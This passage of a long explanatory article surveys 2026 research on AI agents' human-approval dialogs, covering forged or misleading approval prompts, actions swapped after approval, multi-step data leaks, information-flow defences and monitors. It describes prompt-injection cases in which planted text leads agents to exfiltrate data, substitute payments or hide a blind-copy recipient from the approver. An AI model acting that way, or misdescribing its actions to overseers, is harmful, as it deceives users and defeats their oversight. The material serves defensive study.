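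OWASP, which publishes widely used security guidance, recommends human approval as a protection against prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *New "Lies-in-the-Loop" Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* points out that a compromised approval dialog is therefore especially worrying, particularly in coding agents, which often lack OWASP's other recommended protections.

The companies that received the first reports did not treat the problem as a vulnerability. According to Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging*, Anthropic classified the report on Claude Code as informative and outside its threat model, the set of attacks it commits to defending against. Microsoft closed a related report on Copilot Chat without a fix, replying that the behaviour required several unusual user actions, did not reproduce reliably and came with warnings. Microsoft also assumes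 that users review and trust the code they choose to run.

### The dispute over GhostApproval

Anthropic gave a fuller version of this argument when Wiz reported GhostApproval in February 2026. Developers must confirm that they trust a folder before Claude Code starts work in it. In the reported case, the developer had confirmed this and then approved the edit. Anthropic concluded that a malicious link inside a trusted folder, followed by an explicit approval, fell outside its threat model.

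Wiz replied that informed consent requires accurate information, and described the consent in this case as "formally present but substantively empty". Claude Code's permission prompt named a project settings file, but the edit would have changed a different file that controls the developer's computer. Claude had identified the real target in its written reasoning, but the prompt didn't show it.

On 7 July, the day before Wiz published, Anthropic added that a warning about such links had shipped on 5 February in version 2.1.32, nine days before the report. It said the warning came from an internal review. However, Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected and confirms the warning only from version 2.1.173. Wiz does not explain the discrepancy, so it is unclear whether the February warning covered the case Wiz tested.

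Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed their products. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the reports but had not released a fix by July. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) notes that Anthropic was the only one of the six companies to deny that this was a bug, and that nobody had seen the technique in a real attack.

Other companies have used the same reasoning about similar flaws. Adversa AI (2026), a security firm that published a closely related attack in May, says OpenAI closed the firm's report on Codex as a false positive, partly because the user approves the command. Google and Cursor, which both fixed the flaw Wiz found, declined Adversa AI's report.

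The argument continued in November, when 송 (2026), in the Korean news site Wikitree's *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘*, reported that a researcher had found the same flaw in Claude Code's extension for the code editor VS Code. Anthropic had already changed the command-line version to show the real destination, but the researcher said the extension still hid it. Anthropic reportedly answered that the prompt is a sufficient safeguard and that the details it displays are not part of the security control. The researcher asked why the extension requests permission to follow a link at all if trusting a folder covers every link inside it.

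Anthropic is right that a dialog can't protect a developer from everything in a malicious project, because running the project's code may be enough to do harm. But a folder's contents can change after she trusts it, for example when an intruder uses a colleague's account to add a file to the shared project. The prompt is useful only if it gives her the information she needs to decide. The software can look up a link's real destination almost instantly, while she would have to suspect the link and check it by hand.

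In some products, the confirmation prompt appeared too late for its description of the action to matter. Wiz found that Windsurf and Amazon Q wrote the file before displaying their buttons, so the user could only undo a change that had already taken effect.

### When the action changes after approval

Even when an approval request is accurate, the software can execute a different action. *Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026), a study by an independent security researcher, gives the example of a company where one employee can start a transfer but only an administrator can approve it. The administrator reviews and approves a transfer of 20 units to an approved vendor. The employee then replaces the details with a transfer of 2,000 units to an attacker's account, and the software executes the replacement using the administrator's approval.

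This breaks a rule that Kumar calls the *approval-binding invariant*. Just before using an approval, the software must check that the complete operation is materially the same as the one the person reviewed, and that the approval is still valid for the current user, task and scope. If anything material differs, the software has to reject the operation or ask again.

The invariant also covers misdescribed requests, because it compares the real operation with what the person saw. It allows someone to knowingly approve a whole task whose details will change, provided the request makes clear how broad the approval is and the approval still limits what happens later.

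Kumar tested four products with harmless stand-ins, such as a mock payment tool that only recorded the transfers it received. A case counted as an approval failure only if the attacker could not execute the bad action directly. If the attacker could, the software had a simpler flaw that did not depend on misusing a user's approval.

Agno's AgentOS, a server for running agents, failed in all seven versions that met this condition, the latest of which was 3.0.9. Each version executed the 2,000-unit transfer in all five attempts. Once the administrator had approved the original transfer, AgentOS checked only that the run had no approval still pending and did not compare the new details with the approved ones. Kumar knew of no fixed version as of 10 September 2026.

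LangGraph's Agent Server failed in 12 tested versions, but only in a configuration that let someone other than the approver edit a pending action. Here the action changed slightly earlier, after the approver had read the request but before the approval arrived. The server applied the approval to whatever action was pending when it arrived. Denying such edits through a supported setting stopped the attack. Kumar tested servers that keep their data in memory, so the result may not apply to those that use a production database.

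Version 2026.2.23 of OpenClaw, an agent that runs commands on its user's machines, displayed only part of a command but executed all of it. The next version, 2026.2.24, checked the complete command and rejected the mismatch in all three attempts. It still ran commands whose descriptions were accurate.

OpenAI's Agents SDK passed Kumar's test for substituted actions. An attacker could have substituted another action while a saved run waited for the user's decision, but the saved state records the exact call that the user approved. When Kumar changed the pending call, the SDK raised an error and executed nothing in all three attempts on each of two versions.

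The pass applies to approvals of single calls but not to standing approvals, and an attacker who could rewrite both the approval record and the call would not trigger the error. The audit by Kodathala and colleagues found that agent runtimes store approvals without signatures, so an application has to protect the saved state from anyone who should not be able to approve actions.

Kumar chose the four products because they handle approvals differently, so the results can't show how common the flaw is. Nobody has independently reproduced the results. A script gave the approvals after checking what the screen would display. The results do show that the flaw is avoidable, since the safe versions blocked the wrong action without blocking the right one.

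### What an approval has to record

To enforce the invariant, the harness needs a record of the complete action. Kumar recommends storing the tool, every argument that affects the result, the destination, the task, the people who requested and approved the action, an expiry time, and whether anyone has already used the approval. The harness should generate the approval screen from this record. Just before it acts, and after any other software has finished filling in or rewriting the details, the harness should work out the action again and compare it with the record.

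Recording only that somebody approved the run failed in the tests, because the run can then take a different action. Giving the call an ID also failed, since this is too weak if someone can change the arguments and keep the ID. The European payment rule described earlier avoids both problems by making the clerk's authentication code valid for only one amount and payee.

For the clerk's email, the record would need the auditor's address, the text of the message and a *hash* of the workbook. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the contents produces a different one. If the assistant adds an invoice after the clerk approves, the hash won't match and the harness won't send the file. Recording only the workbook's name would let the assistant send different contents under that name.

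The word "materially" in Kumar's rule is hard to apply. A spreadsheet program may store the time of the last save inside the file, so saving the workbook again can change its hash even if every number stays the same. Asking the clerk to approve a new timestamp would waste her attention. But if the harness ignores some differences, somebody has to decide which ones are harmless, and an attacker will look for a mistake in that decision. For a file, the simplest solution is to keep the exact copy she approved and send that.

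Some actions can't be frozen this way. An agent may need to retry a purchase after the price rises by a few cents, or book another seat because the first one is gone. The clerk could approve a range beforehand, as with a signed mandate, and the harness would have to check that the final purchase falls within it.

### What you see is what you sign

This problem is much older than AI agents. A digital signature covers the data in a file, but people read what a program displays from that data. If a contract contains a formula or other active content, the program may display one price on the day of signing and another later. Because the signed data has not changed, the signature remains valid, even though the signer never agreed to the second price.

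The principle of *what you see is what you sign* rules this out by requiring the display to faithfully represent the content that the signature covers. Weng cites a 2008 paper by Jøsang and AlFayyadh for the principle, and 2002 work on documents that violated it.

Hardware wallets apply this principle to cryptocurrency. A hardware wallet is a small device with its own screen that holds the owner's private key. The owner's computer prepares a payment and sends it to the device, which displays the amount and recipient from the data it is about to sign. The owner approves by pressing a button on the device. Malicious software on the computer can send a false payment, but it can't make the device display a different payment from the one it is about to sign.

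The screen and button provide a *trusted path*, a channel between a person and a trusted component that other software can't imitate or alter. The person must be able to tell that the description came from the component, and the component must be able to verify that the answer came from the person. Passkeys and separate devices help mainly with verifying the answer.

Weng applies these ideas to agents and identifies two complications. The first is that the component an attacker may control also writes the description of the action, whereas a hardware wallet writes the description itself instead of leaving it to the suspect computer. The second is that an agent's action may be a command whose effect is hard to determine even when its full text is visible. A payment has a few plain parts, such as an amount and an address, but a short command can start a long script, which may download something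 else.

### Weng's four conditions

Weng breaks consent integrity down into four conditions that must hold for every consequential action.

*Truthful rendering* requires a trusted program outside the agent to produce the description from the action itself. The program can also display the agent's explanation, but must label it as untrusted.

*Faithfulness* requires the description to include the facts that matter for security. Weng lists sending data over the network and where it goes, running downloaded code, accessing passwords or keys, permanently deleting data, increasing privileges and making changes outside the project. Truthful rendering alone does not ensure this, since a program could print an accurate command that nobody can understand.

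*Trusted path* requires that the agent can't draw over the request, imitate it or answer it.

*Binding to execution* requires that no other action runs on the approval given for this one.

The four conditions depend on one another. An accurate description is useless if the agent can answer its own request, and it doesn't matter who answered if the harness can swap the action later. All four also depend on *total mediation*, which means that the agent can act only through the trusted program. An agent that can open its own network connection, for example, may never need to ask for approval.

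Faithfulness can't be fully guaranteed, because no program can work out the effect of every other program. Weng therefore also defines a weaker, *analyzer-relative* version, where the analyzer is the part of the trusted program that interprets actions. The analyzer must report every security-relevant fact it can reliably extract, and if it can't classify something, it must mark it as uninspectable or high-risk. The other three conditions stay the same.

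The aim is then to prevent any *silent approval bypass*, Weng's term for a dangerous action that runs after approval although the user saw neither the relevant fact nor a warning. A clerk who is warned that the system can't determine what a file does can refuse approval. She gets no warning if the system describes the file as harmless because it failed to understand it.

### The cost of admitting ignorance

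Weng built a prototype for coding agents in about 500 lines of code. It analyzes commands, writes the descriptions and ties each approval to a hash of the exact action. Weng only assumes total mediation and the trusted path, so the tests measure how well the analyzer works, not whether the whole design would withstand an attack.

The first test used 1,330 commands from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary programs on Unix systems. Weng did not help write the catalogue, so it is a fairer test than attacks designed alongside the defence. The prototype flagged 90.0 per cent of the commands and silently let the rest through.

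Most of the flags gave the user little information. The prototype identified a specific danger in 405 commands, about 30 per cent of the total, and marked 792 as uninspectable. For those 792, the user would learn that the system could not check the command, but would have to work out for herself what it did.

All the silent passes came through programs on the prototype's *trust list*. The analyzer lets commands from these programs run without a prompt unless it finds something dangerous in them. A shorter list would reduce silent passes, but users would have to approve more of their ordinary work.

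To measure how often the prototype would ask the user, Weng ran it on 28,798 examples of normal commands from tldr-pages, a community guide to using 6,503 tools. It marked 87.0 per cent as uninspectable, nearly always only because the tool was missing from the trust list. It would have asked the user about 95.9 per cent of the examples, counting both these and the commands in which it identified dangers.

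An agent that ran 200 such commands in a day would therefore send its user about 192 requests. The real number would probably be lower, because the guide covers thousands of rarely used tools, while developers run the same few repeatedly. Adding those few to the trust list would remove many prompts, but an attacker could then use a trusted tool without triggering a prompt, as happened in the silent passes.

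Better analysis can improve both results somewhat. When Weng added a check for changes outside the project and extended two existing checks, silent passes fell from 15.0 to 10.0 per cent. But each improvement covers only dangers someone has thought of. An earlier version of the prototype scored perfectly on attacks Weng had written but missed common abuses of trusted tools, so a perfect score on a developer's own test set is weak evidence.

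A company could also avoid the choice by limiting what the agent can do. The invoice assistant needs to read mail, calculate totals and send a workbook. If it can't run arbitrary commands, its harness has only a few kinds of action to describe, each with known fields. Web forms fall between these actions and arbitrary commands, since they have named fields but anybody can design one.

### A card for one web form

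*The Verifiable Action Card* applies consent integrity to agents that operate a browser. Its example is the page mentioned earlier, where a button labelled "Save draft" submits a transfer form whose hidden fields specify a payment of 5,000 to the attacker. The defence's five components handle the form in this order.

*Provenance fencing* labels each piece of text with its source. The request to save a draft is labeled as the user's, and everything on the page, including the button's text, is labeled as page content. These labels may make the model more cautious, but their main purpose is to let ordinary code use them later.

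*The action descriptor* is a structured record of what the button will do. When the agent tries to press the button, trusted code in the browser reads the form and records the type of action (a transfer), the site that will receive it, the recipient and the amount (5,000). It records "Save draft" only as the button's name.

*The risk gate* checks how the form works and detects that pressing the button would submit it. It then compares the recipient and amount with the user's instruction. She named neither, so the gate marks the action as elevated risk. It would do the same if she had asked only for information and the agent tried to submit a form.

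The card displays the descriptor in the browser's own interface, where the page can't cover it, restyle it or add text to it. It shows a transfer of 5,000, the recipient and a note that these details came from the page. A warning appears at the top, and Deny is the most prominent button.

*Execution binding* matters if she approves. Suppose she had asked to pay Alice and the card correctly showed Alice, but the page changed the recipient during form submission. The browser compares the outgoing request with the approved details. Because the recipient has changed, it stops the payment and shows a new card.

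The binding is narrower than Kumar's rule. In the main description of the design, it compares the recipient and amount, and the security analysis adds the type of action and the destination site. Neither list includes an uploaded file, although the descriptor records one. To protect the clerk's workbook, the comparison would have to cover the file's contents.

### How the card performed

The researchers tested the card in a working browser on 24 scenarios, of which 13 were attacks and 11 were legitimate tasks. The attack pages included hidden recipients, inflated payments, misleading labels and planted instructions. A server recorded what each form submitted, so an agent could not affect its score by misreporting its actions.

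The main results combine 293 trials on five models, including trials of the card without provenance fencing:

| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Summary based on the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

The summary based on the label barely helped, because the attacker had written the label. The card stopped every attack. Agents failed about a fifth of the legitimate tasks even with no confirmation, and the card barely increased that rate. Attack success stayed at zero when the researchers turned off provenance fencing, so the protection came from reading the real form and did not depend on the model treating the page as untrusted.

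The paper gives two ranges for attack success without a defence, 68 to 100 per cent and 80 to 100 per cent. The wider range covers all the models in its results, while the narrower one fits only if Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 68 per cent, is excluded. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The narrower range may date from before the researchers added that model, but this is a guess. The 100 per cent figure comes from Qwen3.6-27B, which had only seven trials in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b supplied 248 of the 293 trials, and only these two ran on the full set of scenarios.

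A program played the user in place of human participants. It refused every action that the card marked as elevated risk. With the label-based summary, it refused only if the summary named an alarming action that the user had not requested. The comparison shows which evidence reached the user, but the 0 per cent result depends on the user always obeying the warning.

Agents protected by the card still reached the malicious submission in 76 per cent of attack trials. If real users approved one in five of those, up to about 15 per cent of attacks would succeed. The true rate could be higher or lower depending on how people respond to warnings, which this experiment did not measure.

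The gate wrongly blocked no tasks, but this result also depends on how the researchers designed the test. In the legitimate scenarios, either the form had no outside recipient or the user had supplied the recipient and amount in the instruction. Real instructions are often less exact. If the clerk says "pay the plumber's invoice", the amount and account number come from the invoice, so the gate would mark an ordinary payment as elevated risk. If that happened every day, she would learn to ignore the warning.

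The company could reduce such false alarms by having the gate check its supplier list as well as the clerk's instruction. The plumber's usual account would then pass without a warning, but a new account would still trigger one.

### What the browser may fail to recognize

The card also relies on an analyzer, though a simpler one than Weng's. The browser identifies a recipient by looking for field names such as "payee" or values that look like email addresses, so the card could be incomplete if a form uses unusual field names. Under the analyzer-relative definition, the browser should then warn that it can't interpret part of the form, but the published design has no such warning.

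Adding a warning for forms the browser can't inspect would bring back Weng's trade-off. Many legitimate forms contain hidden fields with session codes and other data that mean nothing to a user, so people would see the warning constantly. A bank or an accounting service could avoid this by publishing a fixed description of its payment fields, which the browser could read without guessing. The service would have to deliver that description through a channel that other pages can't alter.

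Binding works one action at a time, so it can't detect harm that appears only across several steps. The card, like Hossen's gate, also doesn't protect a user who follows an agent's bad advice and includes the attacker's details in her own instruction.

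## Harmless steps that add up to a forbidden result

A harness can describe an action accurately, run exactly what the user approved, and still do something she forbade. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cumulative authorization failure, in which a permitted step completes a forbidden result because of what earlier steps did. Its main example is the invoice task, where the agent is allowed to send only summary totals to an outside auditor.

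### The invoice attack from start to finish

A note among the suppliers' documents contains planted instructions. They lead the clerk's assistant to select the raw invoice rows and write them to a file called report.csv. The assistant then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

Every detail in the request is correct. The assistant is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and report.csv is the file's real name. The request also includes no false claim that the file contains only totals. The clerk expected a report to go to the auditor at about this stage, so the request doesn't look odd.

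The supplier who planted the note gains little if only the auditor receives the rows. But the company has still disclosed other suppliers' prices and bank details, and an attacker would gain more if they could read what the approved recipient gets, as in a shared folder.

### Why checking each step misses it

A violation is *local* if it is visible in the proposed action itself, such as an email to a prohibited address, and *cumulative* if it becomes visible only when someone connects the action to earlier events or to the sources of a file. Displaying the exact tool, file and recipient helps the clerk catch local violations, but it doesn't show what the assistant put into report.csv.

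A list of permitted recipients doesn't help because the auditor is on it, and binding doesn't because the raw rows are already in the file that the clerk approves. The clerk could catch this attack by opening the attachment and recognizing the rows. But the clerk can't always tell where data came from by looking at it. A column of prices could come from a public catalogue or a confidential invoice.

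The same problem arises wherever permissions apply to one action at a time. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may read a confidential document and may also send external messages. The agent can leak the document without violating either permission. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes an underwriting process in which a number determines who has the authority to decide a case. Each of the agent's steps stays within its permitted scope, but together they change the number enough to send the case to the wrong level of authority. The person who should have decided the case may never receive a request.

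In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent makes this mistake. They gave Qwen3-30B, an open model, a calendar task that limited its total disclosure. The model exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each action was permitted. With a guard that compared each action with the stated purpose, it still exceeded the limit in 20 runs, a difference that could easily be chance. With a guard that kept a running total, it never exceeded the limit, and the guard blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

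### One request that does several things

An agent can also bundle several operations into a single request, which the user then judges by the most visible one. Kodathala and colleagues tested a case in which a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The compromised agent adds a blind copy to the attacker and omits it from an otherwise accurate description of the email. The researchers showed the request to 15 language models acting as automated approvers, with no human participants. All 15 approved it when they had only the agent's description but refused when a card generated from the real tool call listed both recipients.

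The card works because the second recipient is part of the call, but some operations are not part of the call. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) describes a developer who approves one exact command that commits changes to a software project. The project's hook (a script that runs automatically before each commit) adds every changed file. Wang built such a project for Claude Code and found that, with no attack on the agent, the commit included the developer's scratch notes in 9 of 20 runs (45 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 25.8 to 65.8 per cent).

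Wang also built a defence that ties an approval to the tool, its arguments and the session. It didn't significantly reduce this failure, because the command that ran was exactly the one the developer had approved. To describe the request properly, the harness would have to work out what the hook does, which again requires analysing arbitrary programs.

Asking about every operation separately would make the extra ones easier to notice but would interrupt the user more often. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most production systems already ask about single commands or calls. The research system IsolateGPT instead groups related actions into one request but keeps each one visible. That seems a reasonable compromise as long as the display shows a second recipient as prominently as the first.

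An attacker can also split one large action into small ones. If the harness requires confirmation only for payments above €1,000, a compromised agent can make five payments of €900 without it. Kodathala and colleagues' reference system counters this by limiting the number and total value of actions over a period. The Agent Payments Protocol lets a user sign a budget, but the developer's software has to store and add up earlier payments. If it doesn't, two payments that each fit the budget will both go through, even if their total exceeds it.

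### How the Cumulative Consent Ledger works

In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues proposed an approval screen that shows the result that the pending action would complete. Their *Cumulative Consent Ledger* relies on a recorder outside the agent, which logs each tool call with its real arguments and effects, and never uses the agent's own account of its actions.

From this log, the system builds a record of *lineage*, meaning which files came from which sources, where copies went and who gained access. When the agent writes a new file *z′* after reading inputs *z₁* to *zₖ*, the file inherits the ancestry of them all:

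L(*z′*) ⊇ L(*z₁*) ∪ … ∪ L(*zₖ*)

Here L(*z*) is the set of sources behind *z*. The rule keeps every sensitive source in the record, whether or not the agent copied anything from it. As a result, report.csv stays linked to the invoices even if the agent renames the file or changes its format.

The monitor has to check how the agent derived the file against the restriction "summary totals only", for instance whether it added up the rows or merely selected them. Knowing that the file came from the invoices isn't enough, because a permitted file of totals and a file of raw rows would both come from them.

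Before a consequential action, the monitor works out the combined effect and returns one of three verdicts:

- *Unknown* means that the record is incomplete. The monitor would return this if the assistant had made report.csv with an outside tool that the recorder couldn't observe.
- *Violation* means that the record is complete and the effect conflicts with the user's restriction, as it does when report.csv contains raw rows.
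- *Allowed* covers everything else, including a file that the recorded steps show to contain only totals.

The monitor checks for completeness before anything else, so missing evidence never counts as permission.

The screen first restates the clerk's intent by quoting her restriction word for word. It then lists the email tool, report.csv and the auditor's address as the recorder logged them, so that she reviews the exact action. If any of these change after she has read them, the system checks again.

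A single statement directly above the buttons describes the consequence. It begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and adds that sending the file would transfer it to the approved auditor. The last principle is that the clerk can check every claim. The screen highlights the two logged events that support the statement, the selection of the rows and the creation of the file, and she can open both. It also shows where any evidence is missing.

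The clerk has to compare the action with the restriction at the top of the screen and decide for herself whether it is a violation, because the statement doesn't include that judgment.

### What 80 people approved

Hossain and colleagues tested the screen on 80 volunteers recruited through social media. Each person used one of four interfaces to decide on six harmless requests and six unsafe ones. The first, a conventional prompt, gave a short description of the action, and the second added the exact arguments. The third, a chronological log, also included the user's restriction and every earlier event. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organized them around the consequence.

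| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Prompt with exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the conventional prompt and the log, and by another 8.3 points between the log and the ledger. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower with the ledger than with the log, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Because that interval includes zero, the study doesn't establish that the ledger prevents more unsafe approvals than a log with the same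 facts.

The evidence that the ledger saves time is slightly better. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero. They also approved fewer legitimate requests with the ledger, by an adjusted difference of only 1.7 points, but the data are compatible with a loss of almost 11.

The ledger did not help people catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. Readers most need help with these cases, and Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may compress such cases too much. They propose a small diagram of the file's history or a step-by-step explanation instead.

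Even with the ledger, people approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests after seeing a correct statement of the consequence. Telling them that an action broke their restriction might reduce that number, but it might also lead them to follow the monitor without checking it, which would be dangerous whenever the monitor was wrong. Hossain and colleagues call for a study that uses deliberately false or incomplete statements to see whether people notice.

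The researchers hadn't registered their analyses in advance, and each interface had only 20 users. Half of the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than a clerk would normally see.

### How well the monitor works by itself

The volunteers always saw correct statements, but in real use the monitor must first detect the violation. In a separate test without participants, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, or 89.2 per cent. It missed seven and returned "unknown" for the other six. On 120 matching harmless actions, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. It caught 95.0 per cent of local violations and 86.2 per cent of cumulative ones. The 120 violations were scripted variants of 24 attacks, so they are much less varied than 120 separate attacks would be.

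The full monitor detected 69 of the 80 cumulative violations. It detected 48 without lineage, 16 without any memory of earlier steps, and 30 without the user's own restriction. Removing that restriction also raised false alerts from 5 to 15. A general warning about sensitive files is therefore a poor substitute for knowing what the user prohibited.

Hossain and colleagues also used the monitor as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. An agent built on Llama 3.1 8B carried out unauthorized actions in 43.3 per cent of attack runs without the gate and 5.0 per cent with it. With the gate, it completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104. For a second agent, built on Qwen3 8B, the gate reduced the rate of unauthorized actions from 48.3 to 5.8 per cent, and the agent also completed four fewer harmless tasks. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates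 without the gate are weak evidence about current agents.

The gate depends on a complete record. With part of the log withheld, the monitor detected only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every unknown case reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7 per cent. A company whose assistant uses many outside services would often have an incomplete record, since it can't log what happens to a file inside someone else's software.

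Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to the user, telling them what evidence is missing, and letting the gate decide the rest. This is sensible, but they didn't test the monitor and the reviewers together.

### Blocking the flow without asking

The lineage rule comes from *information-flow control*, an older method in which software labels data and checks the labels before the data leaves. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes labels that list who may read something. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read anything made from both. In the clerk's company, the label on the invoices would list her colleagues but not the auditor. Report.csv would inherit that label, so the harness would refuse, without asking anyone, to send the file.

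CaMeL, described earlier as a defence against forged records, uses such labels and separates planning from reading. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its parts. One model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted documents. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and tags each value with its origin so that policies can check the value before a tool uses it.

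In the invoice case, the planted note can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads it. The note could still make the reading model return raw rows where the program expected totals. The program would then send those rows to the auditor as planned. Stopping this requires a policy about the data, so it matters whether a test of CaMeL had such policies switched on.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that an agent divides among several others. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) compared CaMeL with and without policies on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a common test of agent security. It also cites results for TypeGuard, a similar system, on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and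 Alshabandar, 2026) reports CaMeL's original 2025 result on all of AgentDojo.

| Test | Protection added | Completed without it | Completed with it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 2025 | CaMeL | 84% | 77% | Aljumaily and colleagues |
| AssetOpsBench, GPT-5.5 | CaMeL without data policies | 87.5% | 82.1% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| AssetOpsBench, Claude Fable 5 | CaMeL without data policies | 88.4% | 67.0% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
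| Banking, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL's data policies | 66.7% | 37.5% | Garby and colleagues |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | CaMeL's data policies | 70.8% | 37.5% | Garby and colleagues |
| Slack | TypeGuard's data policies | 71.4% | 38.1% | Garby and colleagues |

Without data policies, most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to write the whole program before it saw any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected in a document, but CaMeL can follow only the paths already in its program. Stronger models tend to plan for more cases, though Claude Fable 5 still lost about 21 points.

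The data policies reduce performance much more. The exact size of the drop in banking is uncertain because the result rests on only 16 tasks, each run three times, but the Slack tasks show a similar drop. The clerk would still need these policies, because the configuration with the smaller drop keeps the plan intact but doesn't check whether the file contains totals or raw rows.

### Letting the totals out

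"Summary totals only" illustrates why strict policies block so much legitimate work. The totals come from the invoices and inherit their label, so a system that stops the raw rows also stops the email the clerk asked for. Somebody has to authorize an exception for the derived data, called *declassification*. For simple totals, ordinary code could add up the column and mark only the result as fit to send. A written summary is harder, because the software has to determine how much of the original the summary reveals.

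*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which gives that judgment to a separate language model. An interceptor examines every attempt to write or share something. When necessary, it has the separate model, which doesn't see the agent's conversation, compare the protected records with the proposed output. In one attack, an outsider disguised a request for private information as work on a shared document. FlowSeal reduced the leak rate from 52.2 to 0.5 per cent. It scored 72.4 per cent across the harmless tasks, against 75.9 per cent for the best of the other defences. The researchers didn't test prompt injection, so the figures don't show how FlowSeal would handle the supplier's note.

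Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, which can decide in advance to trust a particular piece of untrusted data, such as a file the user told it to act on (called *endorsement*). With policies always on, the agent completed 64.6 to 75.0 per cent of the banking tasks, depending on the model, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The labels correctly recorded where the instruction came from but couldn't show that the payment was fraudulent.

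Labels also protect data only where the software tracks them. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can disappear when one agent delegates to another. The first agent may insert text from a document into the instructions it sends, and the second treats that text as its user's request. Their extension to CaMeL sends instructions and data separately. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent and none with the extension.

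### A leak that no single run reveals

Some leaks don't appear in even a complete record of a task. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why she is busy. In one run, a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In a second run, identical except that the meeting is a confidential interview, the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free, so either offer would be fine by itself, and only comparing the two runs shows that the offer depended on why she was busy.

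The restriction requires two runs to disclose the same thing if they differ only in information the assistant isn't allowed to use. A single run can't break this rule, because there is nothing to compare it with. So a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must let every run pass, even with a better model or a more detailed ledger.

When nine language models checked one action at a time, they behaved much as the proof predicts. Eight never blocked the leak in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked it in three, about as rarely as it blocked a harmless task. When the researchers showed them both runs, eight recognized the leak every time, and Llama 4 Maverick recognized it in 17 of 30 trials. These detection results don't measure how often agents leak in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't do so in any of 80 trials.

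The simplest protection is to withhold the secret from the part of the system that writes to outsiders. A scheduling program needs only a list of free slots to propose times. If the component that writes to the auditor receives only the calculated totals, it has no invoice rows to leak.

### Asking only when the rules can't decide

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison makes information-flow control look worse than it is. The protected system has to finish each task without help, while the unprotected one may take any action. In practice, a company would make the unprotected agent ask a person before every consequential action. A fairer comparison would count how many approvals each system needs for the same amount of work.

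On AgentDojo, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals across the tasks it completed with OpenAI's o3-mini. Adding labels, and asking only when an action failed the policy check, reduced this to 32.4. A more sophisticated system called FIDES needed 18.8 and completed about the same share of tasks. FIDES finished 50.1 per cent of the tasks without asking for approval, compared with 24.3 per cent for the agent without labels.

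Kolluri and colleagues reduced the number further by letting their agent ask the user to endorse a document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves nine interruptions, but the endorsement also covers any job an attacker has planted in the email.

They deliberately left out a similar shortcut for confidential data. Whether data should be released depends on the situation, so they prefer to ask about each transfer. The harness can therefore block report.csv when its label forbids the auditor, but a request for an exception still goes to the clerk. She can at least see from the label that the file came from the invoices, which the original request did not show.

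The approvals in these tests were hypothetical. Kolluri and colleagues counted the requests and assumed that a person would answer each one correctly.

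## How often people catch a dangerous request

Confirmation requests protect a user only if she refuses the dangerous ones. Several studies from 2026 found that people often fail to do so. In the study with the most participants, people approved about six in seven dangerous commands.

### One dangerous prompt per session

Claude Code used to ask its users to approve most commands one at a time. In its *auto mode*, a language model acting as a classifier reviews proposed actions instead and blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the classifier with people.

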